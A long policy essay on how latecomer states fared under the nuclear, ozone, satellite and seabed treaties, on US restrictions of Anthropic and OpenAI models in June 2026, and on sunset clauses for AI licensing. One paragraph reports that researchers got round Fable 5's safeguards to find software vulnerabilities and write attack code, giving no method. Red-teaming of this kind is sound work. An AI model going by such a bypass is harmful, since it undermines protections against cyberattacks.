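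Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 by comparing members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against 1.14% for a member. CSIS considers this the most credible estimate so far. It could still be wrong, because a government that wants a bomb has a strong reason to hide this from researchers as well as inspectors. But hidden differences between countries would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

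If the estimate is even roughly right, the treaty both made the world safer and entrenched the nuclear powers, because each country it dissuaded from building nuclear weapons did not catch up. Many latecomers probably thought this a fair exchange, since a country may benefit more from a neighbour not having nuclear weapons than from its own right to build them.

### Ozone: more time and somebody else's money

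CFCs are cheap gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans. They destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. When governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, rich countries used most of the world's CFCs, and their chemical companies led the search for substitutes. China and India used very little per person but expected refrigerator sales to grow hugely. If they had stayed out of the treaty and used CFCs, they could eventually have undone much of what the rich countries achieved.

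The Montreal Protocol let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year meet each limit ten years late. After governments tightened the limits, rich countries had to stop nearly all use of CFCs by 1996, and developing countries by 2010. Members would penalize countries outside the agreement by refusing to buy CFCs, and later certain products containing CFCs, from them.

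China and India did not accept this offer and held out for money. In 1990 governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. Its first budget was $160 million for three years, and donors agreed to add as much as $80 million if more countries joined, with China and India mainly in mind. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

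Developing countries also gained some control over the money. They hold half the seats on the committee that runs the fund, and a contested decision needs a majority of both the developing and the developed members. If promised money or technology does not arrive, a developing country can notify the other parties to the treaty that it cannot meet its limits, and they may not begin proceedings against it until they have considered the notice. The nuclear treaty does not similarly tie other countries' obligations to what the leading states provide.

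The leading states kept paying into the Multilateral Fund. The fund's figures show that its three-year budget rose to $510 million for 1994–96 and stayed between $450 million and $573 million until 2023. The budget for 2024–26 was a record $965 million, of which $525.6 million was new contributions. The rest was $428.7 million carried over from the previous period and $10.7 million in interest, according to UNEP's *Decision XXXV/1*.

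Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances under the Montreal Protocol, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The agreement has not preserved the old industrial ranking. China has become the largest producer of HFCs, the gases that replaced CFCs in many products. Its industry would probably have grown anyway, but the protocol gave it time to comply and helped pay for new factories.

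Funding did not guarantee honest reporting. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of a banned CFC, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. KT Press describes a similar concern about HFC-23, because atmospheric measurements do not match what countries report. Scientists could detect these discrepancies because the gases mix into air that anyone can sample, but no comparable measurement would reveal a secretly trained AI model.

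The payments may also be getting less reliable. In 2016 members agreed to reduce HFCs, which warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer, and again gave developing countries more time. The treaty's expert panel estimated that those countries would need $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion for 2027–29, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million, or 41% to 57% of the estimated need. According to allAfrica, only $360 million of this is new. That is nearly a third less new money than in the previous period.

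### Satellites: a place in the queue

A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the earth once a day, so it appears to stand still and a fixed dish can receive its signal. Satellites that use the same frequencies have to keep some distance apart. If they had to be two degrees apart, for instance, the orbit would have room for 180, many of them over oceans, where they would have few customers.

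The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, mostly gives priority to the government that files its satellite plans first. Anyone who files later must avoid interfering with satellites already in the queue. This seemingly neutral rule favoured the United States, the Soviet Union and other rich countries, which could launch satellites decades before most others.

In December 1976 a group of equatorial countries including Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Kenya met in Bogotá and declared that the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory were their natural resources. They said other countries needed permission to keep satellites there. Few governments accepted this, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming any part of space.

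The wider campaign for fair access did better. Each country has one vote at the ITU, so developing countries had a majority. A 1977 conference reserved orbital positions for television satellites for countries in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Pacific. In 1988 another conference gave every member at least one position for its own communications on certain frequencies. Outside these two plans, positions were still allocated first come, first served.

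A reserved orbital position is of little use without a satellite, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars including launch and insurance, and many of these positions stayed empty for decades. Later satellites from other countries made some positions so prone to interference that a 2019 conference let the affected countries, mostly African, apply for replacements.

Some latecomers did well without having orbital positions reserved for them. Indonesia had an American-built satellite in orbit months before it signed the Bogotá declaration. Tonga, a country of about 100,000 people, filed for 16 positions around 1990, kept far fewer after other operators objected, and made money by leasing them. It benefited mainly because it acted early, under the same first-come, first-served system that put other poor countries at a disadvantage.

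The satellite industry has also shifted toward much lower orbits, where the reserved positions are irrelevant and early filing again gives an advantage. SpaceX's Starlink, for example, uses thousands of satellites in these orbits. By the time a latecomer has spent years winning a share of one technology and can afford to take part, the leaders may be using another.

### The seabed: one site for the miner and one held back

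Lumps of rock containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese cover parts of the deep ocean floor. In the 1960s and 1970s, only a few industrial countries had the money and equipment to explore these areas. Developing countries feared that those countries would take the best sites, so they supported treating the seabed beyond national waters as the "common heritage of mankind". The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, finished in 1982, created the International Seabed Authority to control mining there.

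Under the seabed rules, an applicant from an industrial country has to propose an area big enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value, and hand over its survey data. The authority then chooses one part to reserve for developing countries or for an international mining company called the Enterprise, and the applicant gets the other. The applicant does not know which part it will receive, so it has little reason to make one worse. For some other kinds of deposit, it can offer the Enterprise a share in its project instead of a second site.

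The original terms went much further. Miners had to be willing to sell their technology to the Enterprise, member states had to help pay for its first mine, and production limits protected countries that mined the same metals on land. A grandfathering rule gave priority to "pioneer investors", the countries and companies that had already spent $30 million on exploration. But developing countries had two extra years to qualify, and India became one of the first pioneers.

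Developing countries had enough votes to write the seabed rules in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but they could not make anyone pay to carry them out. Ronald Reagan's administration refused to sign the convention, and most other industrial countries stayed out too. By late 1993 enough countries had ratified it for it to take effect a year later, but hardly any of them could finance an international mine.

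A 1994 agreement removed most of what the industrial countries disliked. It dropped the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the requirement that member states finance the first mine. The Enterprise would have to begin through joint ventures, and the company that had provided a reserved site would get the first chance to take part. Groups of industrial countries gained the power to block decisions in the authority's council, and the agreement guaranteed a seat to the United States if it joined, which it still has not done.

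The reserved sites survived, and Nauru, Tonga, Kiribati and the Cook Islands have since sponsored exploration in them. So has China, which counts as a developing country for this purpose. But The Metals Company of Canada owns Nauru's contractor, so much of the profit from Nauru's site would go abroad. In April 2025 the company applied to the US government for permission to mine, without waiting for the authority. Nobody had begun commercial mining by the end of 2025, and the Enterprise had never mined anything, so it is too early to say who will benefit.

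### Which concessions latecomers actually received

| Rules | What latecomers received | What mostly stayed on paper | Did the ranking last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Modest technical aid, civil reactors for those that could pay | Disarmament, free exchange of technology | Largely |
| Ozone | Ten extra years and money for new equipment | Some of the technology transfer | No, at least for China |
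| Satellites | At least one reserved position each | Use of that position, for countries that could not afford a satellite | Partly |
| Seabed | Reserved sites with survey data | The Enterprise, compulsory sale of technology | Unknown, since mining has not begun |

Latecomer states gained the most when leading states stood to lose if the latecomers stayed out. China and India could have damaged the ozone layer over rich countries by building refrigerators. At the Seabed Authority, developing countries had the moral argument and most of the votes, but industrial countries lost little by waiting. India won its nuclear exemption after it had built a bomb and become useful to the United States, so a country that had kept its promises might conclude that it would have gained more by defying the rules.

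Four cases are too few to show that bargaining power alone determines how latecomers fare. Replacing CFCs also cost little compared with what rich countries spend on defence, and it did not weaken them. Still, the wording of the promises seems to matter. The ozone agreement named a sum, gave recipients half the votes on spending it, and made their obligations depend partly on payment, while the nuclear treaty relied on good faith.

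Most states without a frontier developer have less leverage over AI than China and India had over ozone, though those that could host large data centres have some leverage. A small state that has never trained a large model poses little threat to the leaders, so it would do better to bargain alongside larger countries, as small states did in the ozone talks, than to seek its own terms.

### Where AI differs

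The governments that signed the nuclear treaty controlled their own bombs and most of the sensitive technology. Private companies own nearly all frontier models, so a government that promised access to one would have to buy it from the developer or force the developer to provide it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests a partnership between governments and companies to provide this access.

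Private ownership of technology was already a problem under the ozone rules. The Multilateral Fund could help pay for patents and licences, but Indian manufacturers complained in the 1990s that foreign owners of the technology for a CFC substitute asked too much for it or wanted control of the business. AI technology would probably cost far more. The fund's largest three-year budget was less than a tenth of what one developer must spend on AI over three years to reach the top tier of the FRONTIER Act.

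AI also changes faster than any of these treaties did. Every country got a reserved orbital position only 12 years after the Bogotá protest, and the seabed convention took effect 12 years after it was completed. The Multilateral Fund took only three years, but an AI developer might replace its best model several times in that period. Ho and colleagues doubt that an international body could update its safety standards fast enough to keep up with AI.

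A ten-year grace period like the one for CFCs would make little sense for a rule about a particular AI capability. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1,000 in ten years. Even if the cost fell at half that speed, it would be about $316,000. By the time the exemption ended, almost anyone could have built the model the rule was meant to control. A latecomer would gain more from chips or access this year than from permission to catch up later.

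The leaders would find such help harder to give than equipment for refrigerator factories, which nobody can turn into a weapon. A general-purpose model can help with both medical research and an attack, and Ho and colleagues expect this to limit how widely an international partnership could share it. Uranium enrichment posed a similar problem, and suppliers held back the most useful equipment even from countries that had kept their promises.

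## US control of model releases in June 2026

For nearly four weeks in the summer of 2026, the US government decided who could use the most capable American AI models. It stopped Anthropic from offering two models to foreigners, and then had OpenAI limit its next model to customers that officials had approved. This is the closest thing so far to a real test of frontier licensing. The first company restricted was an incumbent, although critics say that licences protect incumbents.

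### The order against Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed on sale.

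Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic says in its own defence that every other model it tested, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after the company improved them.

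On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government expanded early access to future models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research.

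### An old law and no published standard

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

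It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. The department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But engineers can also work out a program's source code from the version that computers run, and giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew the requirement.

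Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system in which developers could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which were powerful enough to be covered. The order said that its section on this system did not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

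The letter did not breach that clause, because it relied on export law, but it showed developers what could happen if they stayed out of the voluntary system. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models. He also said the letter had not needed sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications. The process for withdrawing a developer's permission to sell a model could therefore be less demanding than the process for granting a licence.

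In June 2026 US officials could refuse a model, but the government had published neither a threshold nor a standard. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two standards it might have been using. Under the first, it would restrict a model only if the model let an adversary do something that other available models would not. Under the second, it would restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if many other models had the same ability. Anthropic's defence assumes the first standard. The second is easier to apply, and Hoefer notes in its favour that a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread.

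A newcomer that had just caught up with the leaders would have little trouble meeting the first standard, because its model would add nothing new. Under the second, it would have to match the leaders' safeguards before it could sell anything.

### OpenAI waits for approval

OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 when the order arrived. Two White House offices asked it to limit the release, the government's first such request to an American developer before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability. On 26 June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners. It gave officials the partners' names, and they responded to each one. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* adds that Lutnick had called Altman to warn him not to go ahead without more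 agencies' approval.

OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step that should not become the default (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. The Commerce Department's approval of a general release was public by 8 July (Stan, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, 2026).

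OpenAI described its participation as voluntary, but Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the arrangement a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described it as an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that critics also worried that, without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could discriminate between companies.

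There is some reason to suspect that the government singled Anthropic out, but no proof. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had worked with the government to find flaws in Fable 5 and that officials raised no objection when it announced the release. It suggests that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons may have played a part. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) concludes from the request to OpenAI that the government was not singling Anthropic out. However, OpenAI got a private request before its launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people were already using.

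The FDA tends to approve drugs faster for companies it knows well, but Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, and that did not protect it. This counts against the idea that a regulator will inevitably favour the companies it depends on, though it may only mean that an informal system favours whoever is on good terms with the government at the time.

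The critics' argument about cost is stronger. Both companies could send specialists to deal with officials at short notice, and Anthropic could retrain its safeguards within weeks. A small developer might not be able to do either. The delay was short. In the earlier example of two developers, losing 19 days of sales would have cost the small one about $16 million of its $70 million profit. For a start-up with a single product, not knowing when it could start selling again would have been a bigger problem.

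The approvals also gave some customers an advantage over others. OpenAI's partners had almost two weeks with GPT-5.6 before their competitors could get it. A lead that short hardly matters, but if every new model went first to the same well-connected companies, those companies could become entrenched along with the developers.

### Who gained customers

The most detailed evidence comes from OpenRouter, a platform that lets developers choose among hundreds of models. The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) calculated each supplier's weekly share of the tokens (pieces of text) that users sent to models on the platform.

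| Week | Anthropic | Z.ai (GLM) | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek | Xiaomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 19.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 10.5% | 28.9% | 12.3% |
| 9–15 June | 20.7% | 0% | 2.9% | 8.7% | 24.5% | 14.3% |
| 16–22 June | 17.7% | 4.7% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 25.3% | 14.3% |
| 23–29 June | 17.6% | 6.7% | 4.5% | 7.3% | 22.1% | 15.1% |

The post concludes that Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, took most of the share Anthropic lost, but the figures support a weaker claim. Z.ai's starting share cannot have been zero, since the post counts about 63 billion tokens a day in early June for one of Z.ai's older GLM models, between 1% and 2% of the total. Anthropic's loss also looks larger because the comparison starts in the week it launched Fable 5. Total traffic grew from about 24 trillion tokens in the first week to 32 trillion in the last, so Anthropic handled roughly a fifth more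 tokens at the end of June than before the launch.

Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 within days of the order, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. A good, cheap new model would probably have won users even without the order. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that Chinese open models had been gaining on OpenRouter since March, and they held the top four places the week before GLM-5.2 came out. Z.ai's shares rose more than 30% in a day, but investors were reacting to the new model as well as to the order.

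Spending by American businesses changed little. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, which tracks its customers' spending on AI. Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 percentage points in July to 43.5%, the largest gain of any supplier, and OpenAI's rose slightly to 39.7%. The share of AI-buying businesses that paid for platforms serving open models was 6.1%, up from 4.5% in January. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, found that this growth had not yet reduced spending on Anthropic and OpenAI.

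The two sets of figures don't necessarily conflict. OpenRouter's users can change models in minutes, while a company with a contract and trained staff cannot. Fable 5 also accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. And the Ramp data cover American buyers, while the order was aimed at foreigners, so the data would not show whether foreign companies had left Anthropic for good.

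So open-weight developers may have benefited a little, at least among the customers who switch most easily. This supports the prediction that controlling American companies would help Chinese ones. It gives almost no support to the claim that control protects incumbents from small rivals, since the controlled incumbent temporarily lost users and the smaller rivals did not have to apply for anything. But Z.ai, DeepSeek and Xiaomi are not start-ups, and none of these figures shows a small American developer gaining anything.

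### Allies without access

Foreign governments had no warning. Institutions in about 15 countries had been using Mythos through Anthropic's partner programme, and the EU's cybersecurity agency had been negotiating for access. The British government asked for an exemption, but the White House said there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026). The Decoder reported that the European Commission said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, and called the episode a further reason for Europe to strengthen its own technology. French leaders urged their government to speed up its support for Mistral, the country's leading AI developer. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, said American policy had come to resemble China's, in which the state asserts control over the technology.

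Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, quotes the founder of the South Korean developer Upstage, who wanted his country to become as self-reliant as possible. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity, which would have replaced one American supplier with another. Ten days later, OpenAI restricted its own new model. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected governments and companies to explore Chinese open models, Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere until Washington explained its criteria.

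Almost all of this is what people said in the first days and weeks. Politicians who already wanted more money for domestic AI had a new argument for it, and South Korea had begun its national competition to build Korean-language models before the order. Evidence that governments changed suppliers would have to come from contracts and budgets. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, American control is limited because Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does and US export rules cannot restrict them.

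The order gave latecomer states good reason to doubt any offer of access in return for not building their own models. But it restricted the use of a model, not its development, and no foreign laboratory had to stop a training run. It may have encouraged other countries to train their own models, which would weaken the American lead.

The US excluded people by nationality because it used export controls, which separate citizens from foreigners in order to keep technology away from other countries. A safety licence would depend on whether a model was safe to release, and could treat users in Leeds and Ohio alike. The foreign anger of June 2026 is therefore evidence about using export controls as a licence, and a law written for safety licensing could avoid much of it.

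### How a permanent licence would differ

No newcomer had to seek approval in June, because only two companies had models at the level that worried officials. The episode so far looks like the narrow licence that supporters describe, which applies only to the leading companies. It could not show what happens when a challenger reaches that level, which is when critics expect the harm to begin.

Entry barriers also take time to affect a market. Investors do not abandon a start-up over a 19-day interruption to another company's product, but they might if they expected months of delay for every new model. Early market figures can exaggerate a rule's effect. For example, concentration among web vendors rose after the EU's data protection regulation took effect, but most of that increase had disappeared by the end of the year.

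A statute would probably include published tests, deadlines and a right of appeal, as Anthropic wanted. These would remove much of the uncertainty that made the June controls dangerous for a small developer. They would also make waiting a normal part of every release. Officials could come to expect all applicants to provide the staff and computing power that Anthropic offered the government voluntarily.

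The gains of Chinese open models depended on Americans being free to use them. If a licensing law had barred businesses from using unlicensed models, the customers who moved to GLM in June could have switched only to another incumbent.

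## Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

The controls of June 2026 ended within four weeks because the Commerce Secretary withdrew them. A licensing law would stay in force until Congress repealed it, and by then the licensed companies might oppose repeal. The usual remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Supporters of the licence would then have to justify it again every few years.

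### What can expire

If the whole law expires, the government loses its licensing power, and supporters have to win a new vote to restore it. If individual licences expire instead, developers have to qualify again, which can make matters worse for newcomers. In the earlier example, a small developer that paid $50 million for approval but did not have to wait made a profit of $20 million. Another $50 million approval during the model's 18 months on sale would turn that into a $30 million loss.

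A refusal can also expire, which helps the developer. The Commerce Secretary's orders against a model under the FRONTIER Act expire, and the U.S. House text also bars a second provisional order on the same grounds unless the facts have materially changed.

A law could instead revise its threshold automatically, for example by covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used in the previous year's largest training run. This would keep the law from covering progressively smaller developers each year, as a fixed threshold would, but it would also exempt older models that were still dangerous.

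The mildest option is a review without expiry, where officials report on a schedule and the law continues whatever they find. Such reviews can work if the reviewers have power to change the rule. The Montreal Protocol on ozone requires members to assess its limits at least every four years. Members can then vote to tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, which requires two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. They tightened limits this way several times in the 1990s without negotiating a new treaty.

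### Occupational licences

About 36 American states have passed sunset laws since the 1970s, which require periodic reviews of occupational licensing boards and can close them unless the legislature votes to continue them. *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States* (Thornton and Timmons, 2015) found only eight cases in 40 years where a state stopped licensing an occupation. Courts were responsible for two. Sunset reviews led to two others, both in Colorado, for funeral directors and for egg candlers, who check eggs against a light.

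Several of the eight occupations had hardly any practitioners left to defend licensing. Virginia had four licensed naturopaths when it stopped licensing them, and Minnesota had fewer than 100 watchmakers. In four of the eight cases, attempts to restore the licence soon followed. Alabama began licensing barbers again in 2013, and Colorado voted in 2024 to license funeral directors again after investigators found about 190 decaying bodies at one funeral home.

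State sunset reviews of occupational licensing usually recommended keeping the licence, and when they didn't, legislators usually ignored the recommendation. Hawaii's auditor recommended at least three times that the state stop regulating barbers and beauty workers, and Maryland's reviewers said the same about foresters in 1982, 1992 and 2012. About half the states with sunset laws later repealed or suspended them, partly because the reviews took up so much of legislators' time.

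Thornton and Timmons mainly blame lobbying, but they also give a less obvious reason from the economist William White. When a state introduces a licence, it usually exempts existing workers, so the supply of workers and their wages change slowly. When it abolishes the licence, newcomers can enter at once and wages may fall immediately. Licence holders therefore have more to lose from repeal than they had to gain from the original law. AI companies could be in a similar position, since after a repeal, a developer that had just spent $50 million on approval would see its rivals enter without paying.

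The first review should probably come early. *Analyzing the Influence of Occupational Licensing Duration and Grandfathering*, a study of 13 occupations over 75 years, suggests that entry barriers are easier to raise once a licensed occupation is established and has political influence.

### A board that closed on time

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which had admitted no new national airline in forty years, is the best-known regulator to have closed on schedule. The 1978 Airline Deregulation Act ended its control of domestic routes at the end of 1981 and of domestic fares a year later. The Board closed at the end of 1984, and the Department of Transportation took over its remaining duties, including international routes.

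The Act weakened the Board before these deadlines arrived. Opponents of a new route had to show that it would harm the public, whereas previously the applicant had to show that the public needed it. Airlines could also start a limited number of routes each year without approval. By the time the Board's power over routes expired, incumbents had few protected routes left.

The same Act gave small towns subsidised flights for ten years. Congress extended the programme for another ten years in 1987 and removed the end date in 1996, and it is still running. So a deadline alone was not enough to end a programme. Congress had decided in 1978 to abolish the Board, and the Board's chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, agreed. It had not decided to end the subsidies, and the towns and airlines that received them had good reason to ask for extensions.

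### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows American agencies to intercept the messages of foreigners overseas without warrants. The FBI can search these messages for information about Americans. Congress created Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

These deadlines did force some changes. The 2024 renewal made 56, although CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026) reports that supporters and critics disagree about what the figures show. Even critics may prefer renewal to expiry. In April 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, who wants to limit the surveillance, supported a short extension because it "makes reform more likely and expiration makes reform less likely", according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Congress punts on surveillance powers after failing to authorize a long-term extension* (2026).

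Congress extended the power by ten days and then by 45. It lapsed on 12 June, the day after the House rejected another extension by 218 votes to 198. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that Democrats had refused to support the extension while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was acting director of national intelligence. *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, by the privacy group EPIC, blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms. Neither article attributes the lapse to Congress examining the power and finding it unnecessary.

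The lapse made little practical difference at first, because a court had already authorised collection until March 2027. In November the new director, Jay Clayton, testified that the number of communications collected had not declined substantially, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a quick renewal, in case internet companies stopped cooperating. Senator Mark Warner thought Congress could renew the power that year only by attaching the renewal to a larger bill. Reform groups objected that this would prevent a separate vote on requiring a warrant.

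The public debate also lacked important evidence. In March the surveillance court had criticised the search filters that let analysts reach Americans' communications. Federal law required the government to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September, but the government still had not done so by late October, according to IBTimes UK. An AI licensing agency might be just as slow to publish evidence against itself.

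### The nuclear treaty's 25 years

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for promises of technology and disarmament, had a term of 25 years. When that term ended in 1995, the treaty required members to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, without the option of letting it expire.

Some countries without nuclear weapons, including Indonesia, preferred to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for fixed periods, so that they could threaten to withhold renewal if the nuclear powers did not disarm. In May 1995 the members instead made the treaty permanent without a vote. In return, the countries without nuclear weapons got a stronger review process, a call for a nuclear test ban by 1996, and a resolution supporting a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Governments finished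 the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never taken effect, and the Middle East still has no such zone.

The countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best bargaining tool, the threat to let the treaty expire, for promises that the nuclear powers could put off. But that threat may have been weak. If the treaty had ended, their neighbours would also have been free to build bombs, and most members feared that more than they resented the unequal terms. An expiry date gives bargaining power mainly to those who would lose least if the agreement ended.

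In AI, a sunset clause could favor either latecomers or the leader, depending on the rule. If an international rule required individual permits and latecomers' applications were reviewed slowly, a latecomer state would want the rule to expire. If the rule was instead a cap set just above the leader's best model, the leader would want it to expire, because only the cap would let others catch up. Latecomers should therefore be cautious about asking for a sunset clause in every AI treaty.

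### What separated endings from renewals

Sunset clauses mostly ended rules that lawmakers had already turned against or that few people depended on. When a well-organised group benefited from a rule, as with barbers or subsidised airports, lawmakers usually renewed it at the deadline. Section 702 is unusual because it has organised opponents in both parties, and even then it lapsed amid a wider political fight.

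A frontier licence would have a few rich and well-organised holders, so its sunset clause would more likely lead to bargaining over changes than to repeal. The clause could still be worth having. The airline example also suggests reducing a power in stages, so that fewer companies depend on it by the final deadline. Congress could, for example, end licensing first for developers below the top tier, unless officials showed that those developers' models needed it.

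### What current AI laws and bills provide

The leading laws and bills in the table are not full licensing laws. None has an end date for the whole law, but some include reviews or end dates for particular powers.

| Law or bill | Provision | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State officials recommend updates to its main definitions every year, starting by January 2027 | The definitions stay the same |
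| FRONTIER Act, thresholds | Officials review them at least every two years | The thresholds stay the same |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Each order lasts at most 45 or 90 days | The order ends |
| EU AI Act, power to change the threshold | The European Commission holds the power for five years from August 2024 | The Commission keeps it for another five years |

The European clause has an expiry date, but the power continues unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. This avoids an accidental lapse but removes most of the pressure that a sunset clause is meant to create.

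The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, likewise relied on recommendations, which the Commerce Department would have made at least every two years. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, set a time limit only on its override of state laws on AI development, which would have lasted three years, according to Cor Summit (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced the next month, sets no limit on how long it would override state laws.

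The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, one of the few binding international agreements on the subject, has no end date either. Members can leave with about three months' notice. The convention does not require licenses for models, so leaving would free a state only from general duties on human rights and democracy.

Scheduled reviews may also be too slow. LawAI, a legal research group, cites estimates that American agencies take between six months and more than four years to issue a rule, with averages of 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration. If the computing power used in training grows fourfold a year, it grows eightfold in 1.5 years and 128-fold in 3.5. Under the FRONTIER Act, a higher threshold also could not take effect until at least 180 days after publication. Officials could start work before the two-year review, but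 if they waited for it, they might always be setting the threshold for an earlier generation of models.

The FRONTIER Act's main outside review, a yearly report on competition among verifiers, would also miss much of the entrenchment problem, because the bill does not require it to examine whether the rules keep new developers out. Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter, calls this review "useful and late", because it could reveal a shortage of verifiers only after developers had to hire them.

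### If the licence lapses at the wrong time

The main objection to a sunset clause is that the licensing power might expire just as models become more dangerous. Suppose Congress had adopted the licensing scheme Altman proposed in mid-2023 for two years. The scheme would have come up for renewal soon after he told senators that prior government approval would be "disastrous". Anthropic, too, was then asking for transparency rules instead of licences. Congress might well have let the scheme lapse, a year before officials became so worried about Fable 5 that they used export controls to stop it.

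A longer term reduces the risk that the law lapses for unrelated political reasons. If each renewal has a 10% chance of failing this way, a law with a two-year term must be renewed four times before its tenth year and has a 34% chance of lapsing at least once. A law with a five-year term must be renewed once, with a 10% chance of lapsing. But a badly designed licence could then shut out newcomers for five years, which is a long time when a model stays on sale for 18 months. One answer is to review the rules' effect on competition early and set a later expiry date for the power to refuse a model.

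Congress can also decide in advance what happens if it fails to vote. The power to refuse new models could lapse while disclosure and audit requirements continue. Refusals already in force could run to the end of their terms, much as surveillance orders outlasted Section 702. Otherwise a developer could publish a refused model's weights the day after the law expired, and Congress could not recall them by renewing the law later.

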